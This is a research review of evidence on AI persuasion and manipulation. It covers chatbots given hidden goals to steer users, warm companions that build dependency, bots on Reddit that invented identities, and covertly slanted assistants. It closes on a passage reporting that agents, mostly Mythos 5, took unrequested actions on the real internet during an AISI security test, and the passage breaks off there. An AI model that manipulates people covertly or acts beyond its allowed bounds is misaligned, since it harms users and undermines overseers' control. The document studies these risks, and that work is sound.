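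The same experiments can be used to argue that AI persuasion is near a ceiling. In the contest, the unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation and the slowed version about 12, and the unrestricted AI's effect was 4.2 points larger. If each tripling of the number of claims adds about that much, another 4.2 points would take about 114 claims. At the AI's usual rate of some 50 words per claim, that is nearly 6,000 words, which would take about 24 minutes to read in a 14-minute conversation. Adding more information can therefore do little to make a short chat more persuasive, though this limit would matter less for an assistant that someone uses every day.

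Other gains also seem to be slowing. Each 1.6 points from size takes ten times as much computing power as the last, and the reward model helped the strongest models least. Hackenburg and colleagues note that some theories of communication predict hard limits on how far anyone can persuade people. But in their contest, the human persuaders' results don't point to a ceiling. More skilled groups did better, from 4.7 points for members of the public to 8.3 for elite debaters and 9.7 for coached ones. The AI scored 13.9, well above the best individual human's 9.9.

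Binder argues that the limit on AI persuasion is much higher, because an AI could persuade people by finding deals that really benefit them. Binder compares an AI that brokers such deals to a market maker, a firm that buys shares from people who want to sell now, sells them later to people who want to buy, and keeps a small margin. The number of possible deals grows much faster than the number of people. A group of 100 people contains 4,950 pairs who might trade, while a group of a million contains about 500 billion, more than any human broker could search.

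An AI could also use rhetoric or deceit, so its ability to persuade through such deals is only a lower bound on its persuasiveness. Binder expects even that bound to be well above human ability for a sufficiently intelligent model. The diminishing returns from adding facts to an argument don't weaken this claim, because the AI would persuade by making a better offer. But this works only if there are good deals that nobody has yet found, and if people reveal what they want and trust the AI enough to act on its advice. Competition from rival AIs might also eliminate an AI's margins on these deals, although Binder doubts that the rivals would stay evenly matched. The bound is also of little use for judging how persuasive an AI could be in fraud or propaganda, where the persuader may have nothing good to offer.

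How fast models approach any ceiling depends partly on whether developers can train for persuasion. Persuasion is harder to score than a proof, because a computer can't check whether an argument changed somebody's mind. Tadepalli treats persuasion as a test of whether AI's progress on checkable tasks carries over to "fuzzy" ones. The reward model in the *Science* study shows that developers can train for persuasion by using a before-and-after survey as the score, but this takes a real person for every conversation. A company whose chatbot sold things or raised money would collect that kind of data as part of its business.

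Existing results can't show whether the ceiling is near, because the estimate of 15.9 points for the best combination in 2025 and the 13.9 points that newer models achieved in the contest come from different issues and comparison groups. A clearer test would have several generations of models hold conversations during the same period, on the same issues and with the same instructions. If people's answers vary as much as in the earlier example, about 1,400 participants per model would be enough to detect a difference of 1.6 points. Researchers could also hold the number and length of claims constant. If newer models still did better, their claims would be more persuasive on average, and the limits on reading time would matter less.

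Testing Binder's argument would require a longer experiment with real stakes. An AI and an experienced human broker could each work for several months with similar groups of people who have things to trade. Researchers would then compare how many deals each arranged, how much of the benefit each kept, and whether the participants were still glad they had agreed.

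## Whether AI can manipulate individuals through trust and hidden motives

In most of the experiments described so far, the chatbot argued openly for a position, so participants had some reason to be wary. People who ask a chatbot for advice usually assume it is trying to help them, and a chatbot with a hidden goal can exploit that assumption.

### Advice with a hidden goal

Akbulut and colleagues tested this with Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. In each country, one experiment dealt with public policy, one with investment and one with health. In the investment experiments, people thought they were trying out a new platform, and divided an imaginary $1,000 (or a similar sum in local currency) between two fictional funds, one safe and one risky. In the health experiments, people chose between two fictional supplements, such as a sleeping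 tablet that works within 20 minutes but leaves 30% of users groggy, and a slower one with few side effects.

About a third of the participants read six information cards that favoured one option. The rest exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model, which had secret instructions to push one option. For half of these people, the model also had instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. For the other half, it had only the hidden goal and instructions not to deceive anyone or make things up.

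Participants rated their view on a 0–100 scale before and after. Those who started on the opposite side from the model or cards counted as having switched if they crossed the midpoint. Those who started on the same side counted as having strengthened their view if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80.

The researchers also tested whether participants would commit money. In the policy experiments, participants could donate part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group. Investors could stake an extra dollar on the plan they had just made, with a chance of doubling it and a risk of losing half. In the health experiments, people could give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. The table shows the share of participants who switched sides or committed money.

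| Outcome | Cards | Model with hidden goal only | Model also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health: switched sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Investment: staked the bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model had its largest effects on investment decisions. Among people who already leaned towards the fund it was promoting, 42% strengthened their view after talking to the version with only a hidden goal and 49% after talking to the version told to manipulate, compared with 17% of those who read the cards. On policy, the model changed opinions and got more people to agree to sign a petition, but the difference in donations could be due to chance. On health, only the version told to manipulate got more people to switch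 than the cards did. The version with only a hidden goal was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences.

Participants found Gemini more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects, which Akbulut and colleagues suggest was due to its built-in caution about health. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users. For investment, the researchers suggest that a conversation may have helped people engage with the technical details. If so, some of the effect came from ordinary teaching, although the model was biased. Participants who staked a dollar on a plan showed confidence in it, but that doesn't mean the plan was bad.

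### More tactics, but not reliably more success

In the policy experiments, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was told to use such tactics, compared with 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. Yet the two versions were about equally good at changing opinions and getting signatures or donations.

The version told to manipulate did have a clear advantage on three measures. It got more people to switch supplements, and it was better at strengthening existing preferences about both supplements and investments. But the researchers counted tactics only in the policy conversations, where they had checked that the count was reliable, so it is unclear whether the tactics explain the advantage.

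People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it blamed an outside group or cast doubt on sources such as the news media. These are only correlations. For example, the model may have appealed to fear mainly when people were already resisting. The researchers also didn't correct for how many correlations they examined.

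Counting tactics is also difficult. An appeal to fear, for example, can look much like a fair warning. The language model that did the counting agreed with experts on 95% of clear examples, but with human raters on only 57% of a set of harder cases.

Participants seem to have noticed little difference between the two versions. In the policy experiments, they rated the version told to manipulate 3.5 out of 5 for balance and the other 3.7. They rated both about 4.3 for being knowledgeable.

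The Indian sample also differed from the British or American one in 22 of 24 comparisons. Indian participants were more likely to commit money or take another step on health and policy, even though their existing views strengthened less. These differences show that a test on Americans is a poor guide to how people elsewhere will respond. The comparisons combine people who read the cards with people who used the model, so they aren't evidence that AI manipulates Indians more easily.

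### Everyday questions

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied more personal advice in *The Hidden Puppet Master*. They had 1,035 people in the US and UK each choose a realistic question about work, money, privacy, health or relationships and discuss it with GPT-4o for five to ten rounds of messages.

Some users talked to a model with a hidden incentive that worked against them, such as to encourage overwork, extra spending or emotional dependence on the chatbot. If a user said they were lonely, for example, this model might offer to be the one place they could always come to. Other users talked to a model whose hidden incentive was benign, such as to point out cheaper options or encourage them to see friends. A third group talked to a model with no hidden incentive.

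Participants rated their belief in a statement related to the incentive before and after the conversation. The harmful incentives moved belief by about 10 points out of 100 in the intended direction. Benign incentives had no reliable effect, and without an incentive the average change was between −0.5 and 3.5 points. Giving the model a detailed profile of the user made no significant difference, which fits the small effects of tailoring in political experiments.

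Shen and colleagues conclude that manipulation is most dangerous when it serves harmful ends, but they read too much into the gap between harmful and benign incentives. A simpler explanation, which they also suggest, is that most people already believe they should rest and compare prices, so a chatbot that recommends these things has little room to change their minds. The 10-point shift is still a concern, because participants had asked for help and the model was working against them.

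The researchers repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 115 people to check that the result wasn't specific to GPT-4o. Beliefs moved by an average of 15.8 points, compared with 15.7 in the original experiment. But this average includes movement in either direction, so it is weak evidence that Gemini steers people towards a hidden goal.

Shen and colleagues also describe a 2025 experiment by Sahand Sabour and colleagues, in which chatbots with hidden aims moved people towards harmful options in financial and emotional decisions. Chatbots given only a hidden incentive were nearly as effective as those also given explicit psychological strategies. Together with the policy results from Akbulut and colleagues, this suggests that the hidden goal often matters more than the tactics. A model can pursue such a goal by choosing what to mention, which a search for phrases that express guilt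 or false urgency would not detect.

### A month with a companion

These experiments involved only one conversation, whereas a romance scammer works on a victim for weeks. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) followed 3,534 people in the UK for longer. 2,028 of them talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and the other 1,506 talked to it once and answered questions again a month later.

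Kirk and colleagues trained a "steering vector" to control precisely how hard the chatbot, Llama 3.1 70B, tried to form a relationship. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers as it works. The steering vector is a set of numbers that makes the model's replies warmer and more personal when added to those lists, and colder and more formal when subtracted. The researchers could set its strength anywhere from −1 to +1. Unlike a written instruction, this setting is hard for users to override by asking the chatbot to behave differently. The warmer versions joked, disclosed things about "themselves" and claimed to have feelings.

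At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth conversation the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people had tired of the warm versions and grown to like the cold ones. People never rated the warm versions significantly more helpful.

Attachment, however, increased. Each week, participants rated how sad they felt when their conversations ended. Sadness was 6 points higher on average with the warm versions and rose faster, mostly in the last week, when people were about to lose access. After a month with a warm version, people were also more eager to seek AI companionship in future, by about 6 points. Meanwhile, their sense that the AI understood them declined. Kirk and colleagues describe this as "wanting" diverging from "liking", a pattern that psychologists also see in addiction.

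Participants varied widely around these averages. For 45%, liking and wanting rose together. The study classified 23% as showing signs of dependency because they wanted the AI more while liking it less. But if liking and wanting changed independently, and each was as likely to rise as to fall, a quarter of people would fit this description by chance.

The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence. The dependency pattern was roughly 4 percentage points more common among people who used a warm version than among those who used a cold one. The difference was about 9 points when the warm version also discussed personal and emotional subjects, as a companion app would.

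At the end, 44% of participants chose to say goodbye to the AI, which took a little time. Their odds of doing so were twice those of people who had talked to it only once, although the researchers hadn't randomly assigned people to the long or the short study.

Attachment peaked at a warmth dose of about +0.5, and the warmest version put people off. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same scale and found that newer ones were warmer. The typical 2025 model scored about +0.28.

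A month of warm conversation briefly lifted people's mood but did not measurably reduce loneliness or anxiety or improve general wellbeing. People who discussed emotional matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with people who had only one conversation suggests that the political conversations helped a little and the emotional ones had no effect.

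In this trial, people with a warm version of the chatbot relied on it slightly more, on a measure that included acting on its advice, and were slightly more comfortable telling it personal things, though each difference was under 3 points. Both changes would be useful to a manipulator. But the trial doesn't show that attachment makes people easier to manipulate, because the chatbot had no hidden goal and never tried to sell anything. A direct test would have the chatbot make the same dubious recommendation to some people on the first day and to others after a month.

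This kind of attachment can develop without anyone planning it. Kirk and colleagues think models may have become so sociable partly because developers train them on ratings of single conversations, where warmth is most appealing.

### Getting people to give up secrets

A manipulator often needs information before asking for anything else. AISI studied how well models extract it by using social deduction games, in which players try to find out what others are hiding. According to Gausen, about 16,000 people took part and were rewarded for withholding information if their conversation partner was an AI. Gausen calls AI systems "superhuman" at extracting secrets.

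Participants in the game had a reason to keep quiet only with an AI, so a model could succeed either by passing for human or by getting information out of someone who suspected it was an AI. Gausen's talk includes no scores that would show which skill the models relied on, or how far they were ahead of people. Skill at this game would also be much narrower than superhuman persuasion in the strict sense, and people may guard a bank password more carefully than a secret in a game.

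People reveal a lot about themselves when they have no reason to be careful. King's College London's *AI chatbots can be exploited to extract more personal information* describes an experiment in which 502 people used chatbots without knowing what the study was about. Chatbots designed to collect personal data got up to 12.5 times more of it. The most effective ones used reciprocity, the social habit of returning a favour or a confidence. The researchers built the chatbots from publicly available models, including versions of Llama and Mistral.

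*Power of Words* (2025), a much smaller experiment with 84 people, tested chatbots that tried to get people to disclose one specific piece of information. Chatbots that used communication strategies succeeded about three times as often as one that pursued the information covertly without them. The best version, which changed its strategy during the conversation, succeeded 73% of the time on average, and participants didn't detect what it was doing.

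Even these designs may be more elaborate than necessary. In the companionship trial, people rated their comfort with sharing personal information at an average of 68 out of 100 across all versions of the chatbot, including the cold ones.

### Fraud and lawsuits

Outside experiments, fraud is the clearest case of deliberate manipulation with AI, because a person has chosen both the victim and the lie. OpenAI documented one such operation, the fake dating agency in Indonesia. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (AI Security Institute, 2026) cites reports that state-linked groups used AI to build false identities and get hired as IT workers by Western companies. The institute's separate research on whether chatbots admit to being AI describes financial scams and fake dating profiles as rarer but higher-stakes than other situations in which people are unsure what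 they are talking to.

These reports establish that criminals use the technology, but not how many people lost money because of it. A transcript can show that a chatbot lied to a victim, but the same gang might have got the money with a person typing the messages. Gausen makes a similar point about reported cases of suicide, fraud and conspiracy beliefs in which AI played a part. Gausen thinks the harms are already emerging, but that the understanding of cause and effect is "still quite immature".

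The lawsuits over harm to users don't depend on anyone having had a hidden motive. Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following a suit by Florida in June (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it wasn't. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and helped with suicide and violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private suits. The company says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

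These allegations are one side's account. The complaint mainly accuses OpenAI of misrepresenting how safe its product was, which could be true even if nobody at the company wanted a chatbot to reinforce a user's delusion. A model that has learned to agree with people could reinforce a delusion by going along with it. If nobody intended this, it might not count as manipulation under Akbulut and colleagues' definition, but it could harm the user just as badly.

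It is hard to establish cause here too, since someone in the early stages of a mental illness may talk to a chatbot more because they are ill. A long and disturbing chat log could therefore be a symptom, a cause or both. Kirk and colleagues found no overall decline in mental health among people who used a warm chatbot, but they studied the general population. They cite lawsuits that followed the deaths of young users, and think the risk of serious harm to vulnerable people is real.

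### What ethics rules keep out of the experiments

Ethics rules keep the stakes in these experiments low, so Akbulut and colleagues used small bonuses and fictional products. Shen and colleagues avoided topics such as self-harm and illegal activity, and Kirk and colleagues monitored their participants' welfare throughout. These limits can bias the results in either direction.

Some features of these experiments probably make AI look more effective than it is. People have little reason to resist bad advice when only a dollar is at stake, and they can't know much about a fictional supplement. Akbulut and colleagues also barred participants from leaving the browser window, so that they wouldn't discover that the campaign groups were fictional. Outside an experiment, a person deciding what to do with a pension can search the web, ask a relative or wait a week.

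Other limits of the research make AI manipulation look less dangerous. The researchers let the model behave more aggressively with simulated users than they considered acceptable with real people. A scammer would not restrain the model this way, can spend months on one victim, and would look for the people whom a careful study protects. Shen and colleagues expect that their results may understate manipulation where the consequences are serious.

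The experiments probably overstate how readily an ordinary person would give in to a chatbot when a lot is at stake, and understate what can happen to the most vulnerable. Even a long trial would usually miss rare harms. If a month with a companion chatbot seriously harmed one user in 10,000, a trial with 2,028 people would have about an 82% chance of including no cases. At the same rate, a service with 100 million users would harm 10,000 of them.

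Chat logs from ordinary use could reveal some of these cases, including what a chatbot wrote before someone came to harm. But the logs have no comparison group, so researchers can't use them to determine what would have happened if that person had never used the chatbot.

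## Whether the effects carry over to elections and influence operations

Experiments usually pay people to discuss politics with a chatbot, but elsewhere a persuasive conversation has to start some other way. Velez and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of how much this difference matters. They built an AI assistant with the usual features of ChatGPT or Claude, let people get used to it, and then secretly instructed it to argue against some of its users' views.

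### Eight weeks with a slanted assistant

The researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. For four weeks, participants used the assistant for tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. In August 2026, the researchers randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For 1,422 people, the assistant was instructed to argue against their existing view on universal basic income whenever it could raise the subject naturally. Another 1,106 used the assistant without that instruction. The remaining 632 did too, but also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey. Participants earned $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

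Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and because it connects with everyday subjects such as jobs and money. Under the stealth instruction, the assistant could raise the policy at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted. If a user asked which jobs automation threatened, for example, the assistant might mention that some people propose a basic income as a remedy, and add a reason to like or dislike the idea.

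The researchers expected nearly everyone in the stealth group to encounter basic income. After five weeks only a third had, so the researchers added suggested conversation topics and an economic news story to every group's version of the platform. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had seen the assistant mention basic income at least once. It did so in about 3.4% of their conversations.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from almost exactly zero to 0.069. Velez and colleagues call this statistically significant, using a one-sided test, which checks only whether the effect is above zero. On a hypothetical ballot measure, the effect amounts to 1 percentage point, though the data are compatible with anything from −1.6 to 3.7 points. The single open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations (0.305 to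 0.412), or 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9).

The open conversation therefore had about ten times the effect. Roughly a factor of two is because some people in the stealth group never received the message. Assignment to that group raised the share of people who heard the assistant argue its side by 51 percentage points. If the message affected only those people, its effect on them was about 0.034 ÷ 0.51, or 0.07 standard deviations. That is still only a fifth of the open conversation's 0.36, so the message must also have been much less persuasive to the people who heard it.

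One likely reason is that the assistant said less about basic income in a stealth conversation, where the sentences naming it came to a median of 54 words, compared with 212 in the open one. Another is that the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while many stealth remarks were weeks old by the final survey. The stealth effect was 0.099 standard deviations among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the subject within the previous 24 hours, and 0.059 with a seven-day window. These groups depend on how people happened to use the assistant, so the comparison isn't a clean experiment, but it suggests that the remarks had some effect and that it faded quickly.

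More remarks didn't clearly produce a larger effect. The researchers used each person's earlier conversations to predict how often the subject would come up. The third of people with the highest predictions averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations and the lowest third averaged 0.78, but the effect was no larger among people with higher predictions.

A smaller test, run on the same platform before the main experiment, gave a more worrying result. Researchers asked participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which quietly took a favourable view with some people and a balanced one with others. The slanted version moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight-week campaign, and an effect of 0.101 remained three weeks later. An assistant may therefore be much more effective when it slants its answers to a question the user has raised than when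 it slips remarks into conversations about something else.

The danger to elections then depends on how often people raise the subject. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026. About 0.51% concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. At the first rate, someone who has ten conversations a week would discuss elections or voting about once every 20 weeks. The broader category of politics, policy and social issues came up in 5.75% of conversations, which gives a slanted assistant more opportunities to influence people, though on many different questions.

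The experiment is good evidence that a few quiet remarks from a familiar assistant, spread over two months, won't convert many people. Even the top of the confidence interval, 0.069 standard deviations, is a fifth of the open conversation's effect. But the experiment can't rule out a shift large enough to decide a close election, since 3.7 points also lies within the margin of error. It also didn't test what happens when a company retrains its model to persuade, feeds it biased sources or keeps up the slant for years. It can't show how long either effect lasts, because the researchers cancelled a planned second survey after finding such a small effect in the first.

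Several features of the study probably made stealth persuasion easier than it would be in an election. The researchers picked an issue on which people should be easy to persuade, paid participants to keep talking, and steered them towards economic subjects. But participants had used the assistant for only a month and knew that the study might expose them to persuasion, which may have made them harder to persuade.

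Some participants in the stealth group seem to have noticed the persuasion. They were more likely than the control group to call the assistant biased and to think it was trying to persuade them, by about 0.12 standard deviations each. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or continue using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that covert persuasion would hurt a company commercially. The evidence for this is thin, because the stealth group trusted the assistant as much as the control group did and sent it about as many messages.

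### The 2026 midterms

Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the American midterm elections of November 2026, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). Groups affiliated with the Republican Party placed 90% of the ads.

Tadepalli reasons that if the ads had changed minds, Republicans should have gained support late in the campaign. Polls would have missed part of that gain, so Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead they lost heavily, and the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. Tadepalli adds that campaigns acknowledged the ads weren't very effective. NPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reaches the same conclusion, and notes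 that James Talarico, one of the candidates who appeared most often in deepfakes, won in Texas.

The results count against a large effect. If AI ads had moved voters by ten points, something else would have had to move them 14 points the other way. The results are much weaker evidence against a small effect. A half-point advantage for Republicans would be too small to detect given a four-point polling error, and October's polls would already have included people whom the ads persuaded in September.

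Ad spending is another confounding factor. Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) put total advertising for the cycle at more than $7 billion by late October, so AI-made ads accounted for less than 3% of it. In the last two weeks of its data, 93% of the spending in Georgia's Senate race and 84% in North Carolina's favoured the Democrat. In those states, ordinary Democratic advertising could easily have masked a modest benefit from Republican AI ads.

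The parties also didn't choose their methods at random. *Democrats Are Betting GOP's AI Ads Will Backfire* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a Washington Post report that Democrats shunned AI ads and presented their opponents' use of them as a sign of dishonesty. If that worked, the ads could have persuaded some viewers and repelled others. But many viewers may not have known which ads the Democrats meant, since *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure.

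The larger problem with the inference is that an AI-made advertisement can't answer a viewer's objection or supply thirty facts in fifteen minutes, which is how models outperformed champion debaters. AI makes video advertisements cheaper to produce, but advertisements had small effects to begin with. The midterm ads therefore provide little evidence about persuasive conversation.

CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes campaigns that load a language model with approved material and let it text voters, sometimes to persuade them and sometimes only to record what they care about. These chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in heavily Republican West Virginia, used them despite being "personally pretty against AI", and called the decision probably the most complicated of the campaign.

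According to Tadepalli, one campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted responded to its texts, and that 10–20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Tadepalli concludes that the texts didn't work. But the figures come from a single campaign, and they don't show whether the people who responded changed their opinions.

### Influence operations

Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on covert influence operations from Russia, China and Iran that used ChatGPT. The first report described five operations and rated them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far an operation reaches real audiences, regardless of how much it posts. Tadepalli notes that none scored above 2, meaning that none gained traction. Many used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

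A low score is good evidence of failure, because posts can't persuade people who never see them. A high score would be weaker evidence of success, because the scale doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind. A story can spread because people enjoy it, already agree with it or want to mock it.

Researchers outside the AI companies have also found influence operations. *digital yard signs*, a report from Clemson University, examines a network of at least 686 AI-run accounts that tried to influence the 2024 US election. The accounts had produced over 130,000 posts. The first appeared in January 2024, and output rose markedly after mid-June. The researchers found no sign in archived data that the platform had suspended earlier accounts in the network, so it seems to have grown for months with little interference. Its size shows that an operator could keep such a network running, but not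 whether the posts persuaded voters.

Tadepalli also cites a more recent case. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing that the chipmaker Nvidia should be free to sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that an unknown account with a stock phrase about American technology has ever changed anyone's mind. That seems plausible for one reader and one post, but it doesn't address the fear that many such accounts could make an opinion look popular, for instance to a legislator's staff.

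These operators' main problem was that they had no audience, and better writing wouldn't have solved it. One could still reply to the sceptics that the operators were bad at their work, since using a model to write slogans and then praise them hardly tests what it can do. The operations in OpenAI's first report also relied on models from 2024 or earlier, well behind those in the recent persuasion experiments.

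A more serious reply is that outsiders know only about the operations that somebody caught. Suppose 40 operations are crude and 10 are skilled. If investigators catch 90% of the crude ones and 20% of the skilled ones, they will find 36 crude and 2 skilled. About 95% of the cases in their reports will look feeble, although a fifth of all operations are skilled. The problem is worse where operators run open-weight models on their own computers, since no AI company can see their prompts.

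Sceptics can rightly answer that a large shift in public opinion should be visible even if nobody finds the accounts behind it, but a small shift could go undetected. Velez and colleagues knew who had used the slanted assistant, surveyed 2,566 people, and still couldn't distinguish a 1-point shift from zero. Anyone with only ordinary polls and no control group would have no chance of finding a shift that small. The absence of visible successes therefore makes large covert effects unlikely, but it is very little evidence against small ones.

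### The covert experiment on Reddit

In one well-known case, covert AI persuasion apparently worked on people who had not signed up for a study. In an experiment that became public in 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used GPT-4o to run accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. According to Linch, the AI accounts seem to have changed minds more successfully than about 98% of the real users the researchers compared them with.

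The bots were persuasive partly because they lied about who they were. Besides the invented rape victim and trauma counsellor, one posed as a black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. In more than two-thirds of the comments, the bots either adopted an identity or targeted one. Readers can't check a stranger's account of their own life the way they can check a statistic, and politeness discourages them from trying.

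This was also the study's ethical breach. The forum's users had not agreed to take part and didn't know they were arguing with a machine, and some of them considered invented accounts of painful experiences. The researchers halted the project after a public backlash. Reddit later allowed the forum's moderators to release the comments, so other researchers could examine them.

The experiment is evidence that AI persuasion can work on people who aren't paid volunteers. It also illustrates how successful influence operations can go undetected, since an operator running the same accounts without a university affiliation would have had no reason to reveal them.

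But r/ChangeMyView is about the most favourable place on the internet for a persuader. Its users ask for counterarguments, read them and publicly credit the ones that change their view. The bots never had to win anyone's attention, so a model that does well there could still fail with the 98% of people who ignore its text messages. The ranking also compares the bots with other forum users, many of whom presumably put little effort into their replies. It gives no estimate of how far opinions moved or whether the change lasted.

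### Slow adoption

Another possible explanation for the lack of visible effects is that campaigns haven't yet learned to use the technology. Republican strategists told NPR after their defeat that they were still learning how to use AI in advertisements and had much left to try. This is weak evidence, because people who had spent a lot of money and lost would probably say so anyway. The explanation also fits poorly with the very rapid growth in spending on AI ads.

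Most of the spending on AI went into a new way of making videos, while chatbots that talk to voters were still an experiment. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) found the texting industry divided in July. Some people expected AI to revolutionise campaigning because it could answer voters' questions and collect data about their concerns. Others thought political texts were a limited and annoying tool that AI wouldn't improve.

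The data that AI companies gathered in this cycle may be their more lasting product. *Postmortem of AI ads* (Javaid, 2026) reports that it will help target future advertisements at very specific audiences. The experiments so far give little reason to expect much from this, because tailoring messages to the reader added less than half a point in the largest of them. The data could still be valuable for finding the people who will reply at all, which those experiments don't measure.

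### What it costs to persuade a voter

If attention is scarce, methods are best compared by their cost per person persuaded, including the cost of reaching everyone who ignores the message. Zhongren Chen and colleagues, whom Simon cites, estimate this cost at $48 to $75 with a language model and $100 by traditional methods. With $1 million, a campaign could persuade 10,000 voters by traditional methods or about 13,000 to 21,000 with a model. That difference would help a campaign, but a well-funded campaign would still be far ahead of a poor one.

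Estimates of the cost per persuaded voter can't be scaled up to a whole election. At $100 per voter, the $7 billion spent on advertising in the midterms would have persuaded 70 million people. Opposing campaigns cancel out much of each other's work, and they soon run out of people who are easy to persuade. The estimates are more useful for comparing two methods under similar conditions than for predicting election results.

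An example shows where the cost comes from. Suppose a campaign has a chatbot text 100,000 people about a ballot measure and gets the reply rates that Tadepalli reports. Suppose also that a conversation with someone who stays engaged moves support by 21 percentage points, as the open conversation did in the eight-week experiment.

| Step | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| People texted | 100,000 | 100,000 |
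| People who reply (1.7%) | 1,700 | 1,700 |
| Of those, people who stay engaged (10–20%) | 170 | 340 |
| Net gain in supporters (21 points) | 36 | 71 |

So the campaign gains between 36 and 71 supporters. If each text costs 3 cents, an invented price, the campaign spends $3,000, or about $42 to $84 per supporter gained. A very low reply rate therefore doesn't make texting a waste of money, but it does limit how many people a campaign can persuade, because the campaign soon runs out of telephone numbers. In a state with 5 million voters, texting all of them would gain about 1,800 to 3,600 supporters, and an opponent could do the same.

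Several of the assumptions favor a high estimate. People who answer a campaign's texts are probably unusual, since some already agree and others want to argue. The 21-point effect was measured minutes after the conversation, and if half of it wore off before the vote, the gain would be 18 to 36 people. Opinions on basic income were also easy to change. In the experiment on the 2024 presidential election, about one American in 25 reported a different voting intention, and at that rate the campaign would win over only 7 to 14 people.

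The calculation may be too strict in assuming no effect on the 80–90% of repliers who dropped out within an hour, since the persuasive chats in most experiments took 15 minutes or less. But even if all 1,700 repliers had conversations as effective as those, the campaign would gain 357 people, or about one in 280 of those it texted.

### Who already has an audience

If 100,000 people regularly use an AI assistant, its owner could have it slip in arguments on the same subject, and the arguments would reach them without anyone having to answer a text from a stranger. A shift of 1 percentage point, the stealth result from the eight-week experiment, would be about 1,000 people. The texting campaign would have to contact between 1.4 and 2.8 million people to win over as many.

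The 1-point figure already includes users who never encountered the message, so it doesn't need to be reduced further to account for reach. However, it is very uncertain, with a confidence interval that runs from 1,600 people moved in the wrong direction to 3,700 moved in the intended one. It also depends on the assumption that ordinary users would talk to the assistant as much as paid participants did, and about subjects that offer as many openings. Abortion came up in 0.04% of conversations on the researchers' platform, so a restrained assistant would almost never get the chance to influence users' views on it.

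Even with these doubts, the comparison changes which misuse looks most dangerous in an election. A foreign agency or a small campaign can use a very persuasive model and still reach almost nobody. The owner of a popular assistant, or a government that can pressure the owner, can achieve more with a much weaker effect. A 1-point shift among 50 million users in a country would be 500,000 people. A rival can't easily respond, because it doesn't know which users received the message and can't see their conversations.

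A chatbot's owner may find it difficult to push a view without being noticed. Velez and colleagues give the example of Grok, which in May 2025 brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or sinus treatments. Newspapers soon reported it. To test a more forceful approach, the researchers took 437 messages to which the stealth assistant had replied by mentioning basic income, and generated new replies using the openly persuasive instruction. A model trained to predict which replies people prefer scored the new replies 0.41 standard deviations lower than the originals.

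A company that wanted a larger effect would therefore have to risk annoying its users or wait for them to raise politics. The social-media test suggests that waiting could be worthwhile. If more people start asking assistants how to vote, the company would no longer need to bring politics into unrelated conversations.

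## Whether models deceive and pressure people without being told to

In nearly all the experiments and campaigns described so far, a person told the model what to argue for. A model that used people for its own ends would have to deceive or pressure them without being told to. The clearest evidence that this can happen comes from a security test that went wrong in July 2026.

### The maintainer and the invented reviewer

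To test how well models can attack computer networks, AISI asked agents to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated network. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 runs, the agent went outside the exercise and took actions on the real internet that nobody had asked for. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. Most of the 19 were part of one long sequence by one Mythos 5 agent.

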